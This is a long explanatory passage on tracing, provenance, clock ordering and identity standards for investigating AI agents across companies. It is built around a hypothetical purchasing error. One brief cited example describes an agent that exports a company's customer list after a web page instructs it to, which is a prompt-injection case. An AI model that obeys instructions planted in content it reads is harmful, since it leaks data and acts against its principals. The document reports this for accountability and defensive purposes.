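OpenTelemetry had not finished these conventions by early December 2026, although some published accounts suggest otherwise. Its own overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, gave their status as "Development" in April. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository (an online store for a project's files), where Wang found no official release on 21 August. Holloran reported on 4 December that everything in it was still marked Development. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) is therefore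 wrong to state that the part for calls to models left experimental status early in the year, and Business Tech Navigator is wrong to report the release of a stable specification.

Two companies' traces may therefore use different names for the same thing. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old names unless a user asks for the new ones, so both will be in use for some time. An investigator who knows which version each company used can translate between them.

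A mismatch is harder to notice when the name is the same but the meaning differs. Under the conventions, the count of input tokens should include cached text, which the provider has stored from an earlier call and does not need to process again. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes cached text and Anthropic's leaves it out. A developer who copies both numbers into the same field makes much the same mistake as the broker's agent, which kept the number without its unit.

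Retries can mislead investigators in a similar way. The span for a model call should cover the whole operation, including any automatic retries, so the hospital's trace may show one call where the model company's log shows two or three requests. An investigator who concluded from the extra requests that the trace was missing spans would search for records that never existed.

### Passing the trace through a tool connection

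Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. OpenTelemetry's conventions for these connections, set out in *MCP*, are also still in development. They include fields for the method the agent called, the protocol version and the address of a resource such as a file or a database.

The W3C format is for web requests, so the protocol needed its own place for the trace identifier. A rule, now final, puts it in the `_meta` part of each message, under the names W3C uses. The rule also covers "baggage", a W3C format for labels that travel with a request. Without an agreed name, one developer might have used `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and each one's software would have missed the other's valid identifier. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that also has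 a `_meta` field, describes the same kind of mismatch and aims to settle where the identifier goes.

Even when a rule requires messages to carry the identifier, the software has to add it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to modify private code in version 1 of MCP's Python software before a tool's spans will join the agent's trace. Version 2 passes the identifier on automatically. So whether the broker's trace continues into its ordering tool could depend on which version a programmer installed.

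### The arithmetic of sampling

Tracing systems usually keep only a sample of traces, because recording every request on a busy service costs too much. This matters little to engineers looking for slow machines, since a fault that slows thousands of requests will show up in any reasonable sample. But an investigator needs the trace of one particular request, which may not have been kept.

Suppose the hospital, the broker, the supplier and the payment service each keep 10% of traces, chosen independently. The chance that all four keep their part of the same trace is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, and for most requests none of the four would keep any part of the trace.

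| How many of the four kept their part | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| None | 65.61% |
| One | 29.16% |
| Two | 4.86% |
| Three | 0.36% |
| All four | 0.01% |

About a third of requests would leave at least one part of the record behind, and 85% of those would leave only one company's part. Only the broker's part would show both the request for single filters and the order for boxes.

The flags in the W3C header let companies keep many more traces whole. The hospital decides at the start whether to record the request and sets the "sampled" flag to 1 or 0. If the other three obey it, they all keep the same tenth of the traces, so one trace in ten survives whole. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because the caller's software may have a bug, the receiving company may be too busy to record so much, and a hostile caller could flag every request to overload the receiver or run up its bill.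 If each of the other three kept only nine in ten of the traces flagged for recording, about 7% of all traces would survive whole (0.1 × 0.9³).

Companies can also coordinate without the flag. Since trace identifiers are random, all four could agree to keep a trace whenever its identifier, read as a number, falls in the lowest tenth of the possible range. Each company could apply the rule on its own, and all would keep the same traces. A company that could store only 1% of traces would keep those in the lowest hundredth, which the others would also have kept. But the caller chooses the identifier, so a dishonest caller could pick one that no company will record.

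In the filter case, the supplier's message would have had its own trace, separate from the order's, and so a separate decision about whether to record it. Even with perfect coordination under the shared 10% rule, both traces would survive only once in 100 times. If each company decided independently, the message would survive at both the supplier and the broker once in 100 times and the order at all four companies once in 10,000, so an investigator would have the full record once in a million times.

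### Deciding after the outcome

A company can instead hold all its spans briefly and decide which to keep once it knows how the request turned out. It might keep every trace that ended in an error or took unusually long, plus a few of the others for comparison. Sampling 10% of requests at the start loses about 90% of the failures, while a rule that keeps every error loses none. The drawback is that the company must store every span until it decides.

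When a trace crosses companies, the other companies must also hold their spans until someone tells them the outcome. The W3C header can't carry the outcome back to them, because it travels forward with the request. A company that starts a trace and postpones its decision should by default set the sampled flag to 0. If the broker takes the 0 to mean it should not record, its spans will be missing when the hospital decides to keep its own. W3C allows the first company to set the flag to 1 for some requests to signal priority, but the company would have to guess the outcome.

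In the filter case, the failure caused no errors or delays, so a rule that looked for those would have discarded the trace. A rule to keep every trace with a payment above 100,000 euros would have saved it. Nothing marked the order as a failure until the hospital discovered the problem on day 40, and no company holds spans that long before deciding whether to keep them.

Most purchasing agents produce too few spans to need sampling. An agent that places 500 orders a day, with ten spans each, produces 5,000 spans a day, which is tiny compared with a search engine's traffic. A broker could keep the spans of every order and payment and sample the rest, such as catalogue searches that didn't lead to an order. Message text takes more space than spans, but whether to store it is a separate decision.

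### Where a trace breaks

A company may start a new trace at its border on purpose. W3C permits this to protect privacy, because a service that sees the same trace identifier on two requests can tell they belong to one transaction and may guess who is behind them. But W3C calls this risk more theoretical than practical and asks companies to restart as few traces as they can, for example only when requests to or from outsiders involve logging in. Companies may also restart traces for security, since an outsider could send forged identifiers that collide with real ones and make the records useless.

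A cautious broker would therefore split the trace where an investigator most needs it to be continuous. In the filter case, the hospital would have spans 1 to 3 under one identifier, and the broker, the supplier and the payment service would have the rest under another. The broker can keep the two parts linkable by recording both identifiers in its own log when it makes the change, but the investigator then needs the broker's cooperation to join them, as with a coded delegation chain.

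Queues cause accidental breaks in the trace. If the broker is busy, its software may put incoming requests in a queue for another program to process a few minutes later. The trace identifier is in the web request's header, so it is lost if the programmer's code copies only the order into the queue. The second program then starts a new trace, without any failure or warning. The same thing happens when a request continues by email or when somebody retypes it into a form.

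Batching is another problem, and Papers We Love also lists it among Dapper's limits. If the broker's agent combines requests from three hospitals into one order, the order has three causes, but its span has only one parent. The trace may attribute the whole order to whichever hospital came first. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to other spans, including those in other traces, so a broker could link the order to all three requests if its developers added those links.

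An investigator can often repair such breaks by matching the contents of the records. The order number may appear on both sides of the gap, and few other payments that day will have been for exactly 1.8 million euros. This works less well for small, common orders, because a busy broker may handle dozens with the same quantity and price.

The order and the note have no order number or amount in common, so nobody could have linked them by matching their contents. They also belong to separate traces, even though the header worked correctly in both. The conversation identifier would not help either, because the agent was talking to the supplier in one conversation and to the hospital in the other.

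The broker could easily fix this by saving the trace identifier of the supplier's message with the note. When the agent read the note again, its software could link the new span to the old one. That is enough if the note never changes. But agents also merge, shorten and rewrite their notes, and then a link to one message no longer describes where the text came from.

### Recording where data came from

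In 2013, W3C published PROV, a general model for this. It describes the history of data using three types of thing. An entity is a piece of data, such as a message or an order. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so both the broker as a company and the software it runs can be agents.

Relations connect these things. An activity *used* an entity, an entity was *generated by* an activity, and one entity was *derived from* another. In PROV, the history of the filter order might look like this.

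| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's message | Generated by | Writing to the broker, 9 days before the order |
| Storing the note | Used | Supplier's message |
| Stored note | Generated by | Storing the note |
| Stored note | Derived from | Supplier's message |
| Preparing the order | Used | Stored note |
| Preparing the order | Used | Hospital's request |
| Order for 1,200 boxes | Generated by | Preparing the order |
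| Order for 1,200 boxes | Derived from | Hospital's request |

Further relations would connect the first activity to the supplier's sales agent, the other two to the broker's agent, and each agent to the company it acted for. An investigator would start from the order, find the activity that generated it, and see that it used the note. The same steps would lead from the note back to the supplier's message. The nine days would not break the chain, because it runs through the data and does not depend on any request staying open.

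PROV can also represent rewritten notes. If the broker's agent had merged the note with five others into a summary of the supplier's habits, the summary would be a new entity derived from the six notes. Those six notes would stay in the history even after the agent stopped using them, provided the broker kept the records.

When a message passes from one company to another, both need a way to identify it as the same message. The supplier might file it under one number and the broker under another. If each also recorded a hash of the exact text, the hashes would match, and an investigator could join the supplier's history to the broker's without relying on either company's numbering. The broker would have to compute its hash from the message as it arrived, before its software reformatted anything.

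*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, extends the model to AI agents. It addresses a problem similar to the one in the filter case. Agents make mistakes, and the errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. Older provenance systems could record which program had produced a file, but not a model's prompts, responses and decisions. PROV-AGENT adds these and connects them to the rest of the work, partly by collecting information through MCP. The team released open-source software that records this information almost as it happens, and tested it on work that ran across several facilities, including cloud services and high-performance computers.

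Scientific facilities working on a joint project have good reason to install the same software and share what it records. The supplier in India and the broker in Singapore have less reason to do so, especially after an expensive mistake. Either company could still use the model alone, and in the filter case the broker's half of the records would be enough to trace the order back to the supplier's message.

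### What could have mattered and what did

The table above deliberately has no line that derives the order from the note. In PROV, an activity using one entity and generating another does not mean that the second derives from the first. Software can automatically record that the note was in the model's input and that the model produced an order. Adding that the order derives from the note would mean claiming that the note affected the order, which is what the hospital, the broker and the supplier would be arguing about.

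In an ordinary program, a developer can often tell which data a result depends on by reading the code. If the program multiplies a price by a quantity, the total depends on those two numbers and not on the customer's address, even though the program loaded all three. A language model processes its whole input together, and any part of it may influence any part of the reply, so a cautious record would have to list everything in the input as a possible source.

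That soon produces many candidates. Suppose that, on the day of the order, the model's input contained the system prompt, the hospital's request, 40 stored notes and eight pages from catalogues. The provenance record would list all 50 items as used by the activity, and nothing would distinguish the note about boxes from the rest. If each of the 40 notes came from a conversation of ten messages, tracing back one more step would add 400 messages. Even if every line of the record were accurate, the investigator would still have to decide which ones mattered.

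Reading the items helps here, because only a few are likely to mention boxes. It helps less when the influence is indirect, as when an agent has seen so many large orders that another one does not look strange. Investigators can also run the agent again without the note or examine the reasoning it wrote at the time. Both methods need the complete input, which the provenance record identifies.

The record is more useful for ruling causes out. If it is complete and the note was not in the model's input when the agent prepared the order, then the note did not directly cause the mistake. The investigator would then examine what was in the input. They would also consider what the model had learned in training, which the day's records would not show. A missing item can also matter. The broker's agent may have had the supplier's note but no catalogue page showing that a box holds 100 filters, so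 it could not have known to divide by 100. The record would list the note but not the missing page, so an investigator would have to think of the page to notice that it was absent.

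## Putting events from different clocks in order

Once an investigator has found the records that belong together, sorting them by timestamp can put events in the wrong order. In the filter case, this happens with the hospital's first message. The hospital's agent sends its request at 10:00:04.9 by the hospital's clock, and the broker logs its arrival at 10:00:02.1. A sorted list shows the broker receiving the request 2.8 seconds before the hospital sends it.

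That mistake is obvious, but a lecture from UC Irvine gives a more misleading example. An airline's server A sells the last seat on a flight at 9:15:32 by its own clock, then sends server B a message that the flight is full. B's clock is more than five minutes behind, so B logs the flight as full at 9:10:10. Anyone who combined the two logs would conclude that the airline had sold a seat on a full flight.

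Computers keep time with quartz crystals, and no two crystals run at exactly the same rate, as Kessler explains in *Time and State in Distributed Systems*. Typical crystal clocks gain or lose about one part in a million, according to Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. That is 0.09 seconds a day, or about 3.5 seconds over the 40 days before the hospital notices its loss. Most computers correct their clocks over the internet, but an investigator can't assume that every machine did so on the relevant day.

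### Order without clocks

Lamport's solution was to define order without using clocks at all. The definition treats a system as a set of processes, each of which does one thing at a time, and which communicate by sending messages. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in these cases:

1. Both events belong to the same process, and *a* came earlier in it.
2. One process sent a message at *a*, and another process received it at *b*.
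3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither "happened before" the other. This means that no series of messages connects them, so neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events can therefore be days apart, even though the word usually means "at the same time".

The supplier's message about boxes and the broker's order belong to separate traces, so the parent pointers in their spans do not connect them. Lamport's definition still puts the message before the order, because the same broker received the message and later sent the order.

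### Logical clocks and vector clocks

A logical clock is a counter that gives each event a number consistent with this order. A process adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to the larger of its own number and the message's number, then adds one. If *a* happened before *b*, *a* has the smaller number.

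The reverse does not hold, because an event with a smaller number may have no connection to one with a larger number. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. Fidge and Mattern invented them independently in 1988–89, according to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), although database researchers had used similar lists of counters earlier in the decade.

With a vector clock, each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system. Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, give these rules:

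1. All the counters start at zero.
2. At every event, a process adds one to its own counter.
3. When it sends a message, it attaches the whole updated list.
4. When it receives a message, it adds one to its own counter, then compares its list with the one in the message and keeps the larger number in each position.

The table shows both kinds of clock value for four messages in the filter case and treats each company as a single process. The vectors list the hospital, the broker, the supplier and the payment service, in that order. The table leaves out the broker's reply to the hospital, which would not change the comparisons below.

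| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends the message about boxes | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Broker receives it and stores the note | 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Hospital sends its request, nine days later | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Broker receives the request | 3 | (1, 2, 1, 0) |
| Broker sends the order for 1,200 boxes | 4 | (1, 3, 1, 0) |
| Supplier receives the order | 5 | (1, 3, 2, 0) |
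| Broker sends the payment instruction | 5 | (1, 4, 1, 0) |
| Payment service receives the instruction | 6 | (1, 4, 1, 1) |

The logical clock numbers the hospital's request 1 and the storing of the note 2, although the broker stored the note nine days before the request. An investigator who sorted by these numbers would put the two events in the wrong order.

The investigator compares two vectors position by position. One event happened before another exactly when none of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller. The supplier's message (0, 0, 1, 0) therefore happened before the order (1, 3, 1, 0) and could have influenced it.

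The supplier's message and the hospital's request (1, 0, 0, 0) are concurrent, because each timestamp has a larger number than the other in at least one position. So if the request left out the unit, the supplier's message did not cause the omission. We could not have ruled out that cause from the dates alone, because the message was dated nine days before the request.

The payment instruction (1, 4, 1, 0) and the supplier's receipt of the order (1, 3, 2, 0) are also concurrent. The broker's agent therefore did not wait for the supplier to accept the order before paying. If the supplier had sent a confirmation and the broker's agent had received it before paying, the payment instruction's timestamp would have been (1, 5, 3, 0).

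All of this assumes that the records include every message. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Similarly, if a salesperson at the supplier had telephoned the hospital about pack sizes, the hospital's request would not be independent of the supplier.

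### Computing the vectors from logs

None of the four companies is likely to have run a vector clock. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which researchers attached one to every message between language-model agents. Competing companies have less reason to do this. A vector clock's list of counters grows with the number of processes, and the broker's counter would show customers how busy the broker was.

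An investigator can compute the vectors afterwards with a method described by Schwarz and Mattern. It needs only each process's events in sequence and a link from each receipt to the sending of the same message. The investigator starts from the chosen event and goes back to the previous event in the same process and, if the event is a receipt, to the sending as well. They repeat this until no earlier events remain, then count the events visited at each company. Starting from the last line of the table, the search reaches one event at the hospital, four at the broker, one at the supplier and one at the payment service, which gives (1, 4, 1, 1). The only event it does not reach is the supplier's receipt of the order.

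The result depends on what the investigator counts as a process. If the whole broker is one process, everything it received happened before the order, including thousands of messages the agent never saw again. A language model keeps information from one run to the next only if software stores it and puts it back into the input, so it makes sense to treat each run of the agent as a separate process, and the agent's memory as another.

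On this finer view, the note happened before the order only if the run that placed the order had read the memory, directly or through another process, after the note was written there. Reading the memory involves a request and a reply, which establish the sequence of events even if the memory and the ordering tool are on machines with different clocks.

### Measuring a clock error afterwards

Vector clocks don't record the time of an event, which investigators often need. Suppose the hospital reduced the broker's spending limit on the day of the order, but the broker's agent did not hear of the change until after the order. The reduction and the order would be concurrent, but a court might still want to know which came first.

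An investigator can work out how far apart two clocks were from messages sent in both directions. The broker logs the hospital's request at 10:00:02.1 and replies at 10:00:03.0, both by its own clock. The hospital logs the reply at 10:00:06.3 by its clock. Let *d* be the number of seconds the hospital's clock is ahead of the broker's, and assume that *d* did not change during the exchange.

- The hospital sent the request at 4.9 − *d* seconds past 10:00 by the broker's clock. The broker can't have received it any earlier, so 4.9 − *d* ≤ 2.1, and *d* is at least 2.8.
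- The hospital received the reply at 6.3 − *d* by the broker's clock. The broker had already sent it at 3.0, so 6.3 − *d* ≥ 3.0, and *d* is at most 3.3.

The hospital's clock was therefore between 2.8 and 3.3 seconds ahead of the broker's. This does not show which clock was right. The half-second of uncertainty is the total time the two messages spent travelling. If both took equally long, the difference was 3.05 seconds, but there is no way to confirm that from the logs.

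Suppose the hospital reduced the limit at 10:00:08.0 by its own clock, which was between 10:00:04.7 and 10:00:05.2 by the broker's clock. If the broker logged the order at 10:00:04.0, the order came before the reduction. If the broker logged it at 10:00:05.0, these records don't show which came first.

More exchanges can narrow the range. If another exchange that morning put the difference between 2.9 and 3.6 seconds, the difference would have to be between 2.9 and 3.3 to fit both results. If the second range were 3.5 to 3.9 instead, the two would not overlap, which would mean that either a clock changed between the exchanges or someone recorded a time wrongly, perhaps on purpose.

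A range for the difference between two clocks, calculated for the day of the order, is less reliable for the supplier's message nine days earlier because the clocks may have drifted in between. At the drift rate Lamport gives, two uncorrected clocks drifting in opposite directions would move about 1.6 seconds apart in nine days. Messages sent in only one direction are also less useful, because they give only a minimum or a maximum for the difference.

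The calculation also requires companies to record a sending time no later than when the message leaves and a receiving time no earlier than when it arrives. A delay in recording the receipt only widens the range. But if the hospital's software recorded the message as sent half a second after it had left, the true difference could be smaller than the calculated minimum.

### What financial regulators require

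Stock markets have the same problem at much higher speeds, and regulators set limits on clock errors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) has governed clocks in EU markets since 2 March 2026, replacing rules from 2016. It requires trading venues and the firms that use them to synchronize their clocks to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard. US clock rules use the atomic clock of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the reference. These rules support the Consolidated Audit Trail, regulators' central record of orders and trades.

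The table gives the largest error each set of rules allows. The EU figures are from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) and the regulation itself. The US figures are from the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2020 02* (2025) for exchanges and FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* for brokers. A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, and a microsecond is a millionth.

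| Type of trading | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading, at the venue or exchange | 100 microseconds if its system answers an order within 1 millisecond; otherwise 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| Electronic trading, at the firm or broker | 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading | 50 milliseconds |
| Trading that depends on people | 1 second for voice trading, negotiated deals and quotes that need a person's response | 1 second for manual orders |

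The Commission explains that high-frequency traders can send several thousand orders a second. Where people respond by hand, events rarely fall within the same second and people record trades after a delay, so a more accurate clock would add little. The RNT Foundation's *100 microseconds New Standard for US Markets* (2016) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission tightened the limit for exchanges in 2016 so that regulators could better sequence orders across them.

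Even clocks that meet these limits can put events in the wrong order. Two US brokers' clocks may each be 50 milliseconds out in opposite directions, so an investigator can safely sort their events by time only if the recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. In general, the gap must exceed twice the permitted error.

Regulators treat the precision of a timestamp separately from the accuracy of the clock. High-frequency traders in the EU must record times to a tenth of a microsecond. The hospital's log could record times that precisely and still be three seconds off. The EU also requires firms to document how their clocks follow UTC and exactly where in the system they apply each timestamp, and to review the arrangement every year. An investigator would need the same information to rely on the ranges calculated above.

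### How accurate agents' clocks need to be

These rules don't apply to a hospital buying filters. Its agents are also much slower than trading programs, because they normally have to wait for a language model before deciding what to do. The wait depends on the model and the task, but one second is a reasonable estimate for a short call, and a long one can take minutes. If at least a second separates one agent's action from another agent's response, clocks that are each off by less than half a second will put the two in the right order.

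Keeping clocks within 50 milliseconds, as US brokers must, would therefore be more than enough for most agent networks, and ordinary internet time servers can usually do it. With clocks about three seconds apart, the hospital and the broker could easily get the order of two decisions wrong.

Clocks need to be more accurate when no model call separates the events. Once an agent has decided to pay, ordinary software may send the instruction, check the balance and retry a failed attempt within a few milliseconds. Hundreds of agents may also respond to the same price change at nearly the same moment, even if each took several seconds to decide. An agent that places high-frequency trades in the EU would need clocks as accurate as any other high-frequency trader's.

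Investigators can sometimes establish the order of events without better clocks, though. If two hospitals' agents try to buy the last box of filters, the sequence in the supplier's stock system shows which request it handled first. The hospitals' clocks matter only if someone asks which agent sent its request first, for instance because one hospital claims that the supplier favoured the other.

### From order to cause

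Schwarz and Mattern call Lamport's relation "causality", but they mean only that one event *may* have affected another. A cause has to come before its effect, so the relation can rule out possible causes, but it can't show which of the remaining candidates affected the outcome.

In the filter case, the possible causes still include the hospital's request and every note the agent read that day, as with the provenance record. More accurate clocks would not shorten the list. The records would show the same sequence of events if the broker's agent would have ordered 1,200 boxes anyway because the hospital's request named no unit.

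## Identifying agents and the people who answer for them

An investigator can know the order of events without knowing who was behind them. Suppose the supplier's log records that "purchasing-agent-7" ordered the 1,200 boxes. That name could refer to a language model, a program that many brokers use, one run of that program, or the broker itself. The investigator would look for evidence in a different place in each case.

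### What an identifier can refer to

| What it identifies | In the filter case | What an investigator can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model behind the broker's agent, with its version | Look up known faults and test the same version | Which of the model's many users placed the order |
| The software | The purchasing program built around the model | Check whether it drops the sender's name from stored notes; ask other users about similar errors | Who was running it, and which run placed the order |
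| The running instance | The run that placed the order | Find that run's log and see whether the note about boxes was in the model's input | Who answers for it, unless the number leads to a company |
| The operator or principal | The broker (operator) and the hospital (principal) | Ask for records, claim a refund or sue | What the agent did, and why |

The hospital wants its money back, so it mainly needs the broker's name. A regulator who suspects that other customers have lost money would want to know which software the broker used, since every broker that uses it may have the same fault.

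Technical standards do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed how loosely OAuth has treated this distinction, and adds that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether a service should allow it.

Instances are the hardest of the four to define. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user's chat session and its history. It suggests that a session keep its identifier when the user saves and reloads it, because earlier incidents may explain later behaviour. If the user asks for a second version of a reply and continues from both, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original.

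This working definition leaves out memory, so the run that stored the note and the run that placed the order would count as different instances. Only the broker's memory records would connect them.

### Proposals for agent IDs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and which one. Watermarks already do something similar for text, images and audio, but not for actions such as placing an order.

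In *IDs for AI Systems*, an ID would consist of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, so the run that placed the order might be `purchaser-4.2:58213`. The attributes could include documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. Chan and colleagues compare this with an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history.

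In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make them. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, though, the police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, and IDs would mainly save them time. The paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, in areas where agents can do a lot of damage, such as large payments.

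An ID for an agent instance does not by itself identify anyone who can pay a refund. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the missing step as identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the way number plates and registries connect cars to their drivers. As with a number plate, the link need not be public.

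They also explain why existing identifiers are not enough. An OAuth token or an API key works with one service, so it can't link an agent's actions at the supplier to its actions at the payment service, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add a record of the authority itself. Their design uses three signed tokens:

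- A user token identifies the person. It is the same kind of token that websites already use when people log in through another company's account.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the person signs, authorises this agent to act for this person. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, an expiry time and any limits on what the agent may do.

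A purchasing manager at the hospital could sign a delegation token for the hospital's agent, and the broker could check it before acting on the request. South and colleagues warn against writing the token's limits only in ordinary language, which readers may interpret differently, and prefer machine-readable rules about the resources an agent can use. In the filter case, a rule capping spending at 18,000 euros would have prevented the misunderstanding that "buy 1,200 filters" would still have allowed.

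### How a token records a delegation

Agents often act with a token that belongs to a person. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a company's customer list at two in the morning because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Every log shows a legitimate employee making a legitimate export, with no sign that software did it.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, traces this to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. A company that uses unmodified OAuth for agents therefore tends to let the agent reuse the person's token or to give it an API key with very broad access. Both practices make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

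IETF's *RFC 8693*, which dates from January 2020, offers a better method. It lets a program exchange one token for another that contains both the party that delegated and the party that is acting. If the hospital ran the server that issues the tokens, the exchange in the filter case would work like this:

1. The hospital's agent sends its request to the broker, with a token that the hospital's server has issued for use at the broker.
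2. The broker's agent needs a different token for the supplier. It sends the first token to the hospital's server, proves its own identity, and states that it wants to call the supplier.
3. The server decides whether the broker's agent may act for the hospital. The first token can contain a `may_act` field that names the broker's agent for this purpose.
4. The server issues a new token for use at the supplier, and the broker's agent sends it along with the order.

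The contents of the new token could be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://sales.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1791194700,
  "sub": "purchasing@hospital.example",
  "scope": "create_order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.broker.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent.hospital.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The first `sub` (subject) is the hospital's purchasing department, on whose behalf both agents are acting. The outer `act` (actor) is the broker's agent, which is now using the token. The `act` inside it is the hospital's agent, which acted earlier. If the broker's agent had passed the job to a sub-agent, another exchange would have made the sub-agent the outer `act` and moved the other two agents one level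 further in.

An investigator who found this token in the supplier's records would know that the broker's agent placed the order, that the hospital's agent had been involved earlier, and that both were acting for the hospital's purchasing department. Without the `act` fields, the hospital would appear to have ordered 1,200 boxes itself.

The inner entry is weaker evidence than the outer one. Under the IETF standard, a service deciding whether to accept a token must consider only the current actor and the main fields; earlier actors are listed for information only. The supplier therefore has no reason to check that the hospital's agent was involved. The issuer signs the whole token, so later changes would be detectable, but the history inside contains only what the issuer chose to write. Addepalli (2026) objects in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that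 nothing in this history proves the actual path.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving the chain from one exchange to the next. One server might keep every earlier actor and another only the latest, so a short chain may mean that few agents took part or that a server left some out.

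*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login system websites use, would require the receiving service to validate the entire chain. It would also forbid any step from passing on more authority than it received. The broker could then have lowered the hospital's spending cap but not raised it, and the supplier would have had to refuse the order.

### Checking a token from another company

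Inside one company, software can already identify itself fairly well. Workload identity gives each running program (a "workload" to cloud engineers) its own credentials, so it can prove which program it is without storing a password. The broker could use SPIFFE, a widely known framework that issues such credentials, to distinguish its purchasing agent from its invoicing agent. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending the approach to programs that work across several systems.

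The supplier in India has a harder task, because it receives a token signed by a server at a German hospital it has never dealt with. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft addressed to the WIMSE group, divides this task in two. The supplier must obtain the key that verifies the signature, which software can do by looking it up at a public address. It must also establish that the key belongs to the real hospital and not to somebody who registered a similar web address last week. Reece argues that no technical method can entirely remove this second problem. Someone has to tie the key to the organisation at first contact, but the supplier can rely on that link afterwards.

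The supplier could ask the hospital's server to confirm every token, but this would cause delays and stop all orders whenever the server was down. It would also show the hospital where and when its agents use their authority. Reece wants the supplier to decide from the token and stored information, including a list of cancelled tokens, but that list may be out of date. If the hospital cancelled a token at 10:01 and the supplier updated its list once an hour, the supplier might accept the token at 10:30 in good faith. An investigator would need the list the supplier had at 10:30, which the supplier may not have kept.

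Reece finds RFC 8693 inadequate for dealings between companies because a supplier can't verify from the token that each step narrowed the authority, or that the party at the start of the chain stayed the same throughout. Reece also asks for a way to require a person's approval for certain actions, with no agent along the chain able to remove that requirement. Each approval would cover one exact action, so approval of an order for 1,200 single filters would not cover 1,200 boxes. An approval would not prove, however, that the person had understood what was on the screen.

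Even a perfect token proves only what the agent presented. The agent may have another way in, such as its principal's password. If the broker's agent also had the hospital's login for the supplier's website, it could have placed the order there without presenting the token and its chain of actors.

### Competing standards

Engineers have written many proposals to fill these gaps, and two of them are called AAuth. Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, while the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. An investigator who finds an "AAuth token" in a company's log will have to determine which AAuth it belongs to. The WIMSE group is also working on an AI Identity Management System, or AIMS.

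Other drafts build on the `act` field. Prasad and colleagues define six versions of an actor chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether participants only declare it or also make it verifiable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token and to show each actor's type. Currently, a log may not show whether `https://agent.broker.example` is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

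None of these is a finished standard. The IETF's OAuth group held online meetings in September to examine whether some of its old assumptions still hold for agents. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it.

### What governments have published

In the United States, the main work is at NIST. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments in February on a project to show companies how to apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. Their questions included whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

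The project would start with agents inside a single organisation, where their actions are easier to see and control, and would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. This is a sensible start, but it would help the hospital only until its request reached the broker.

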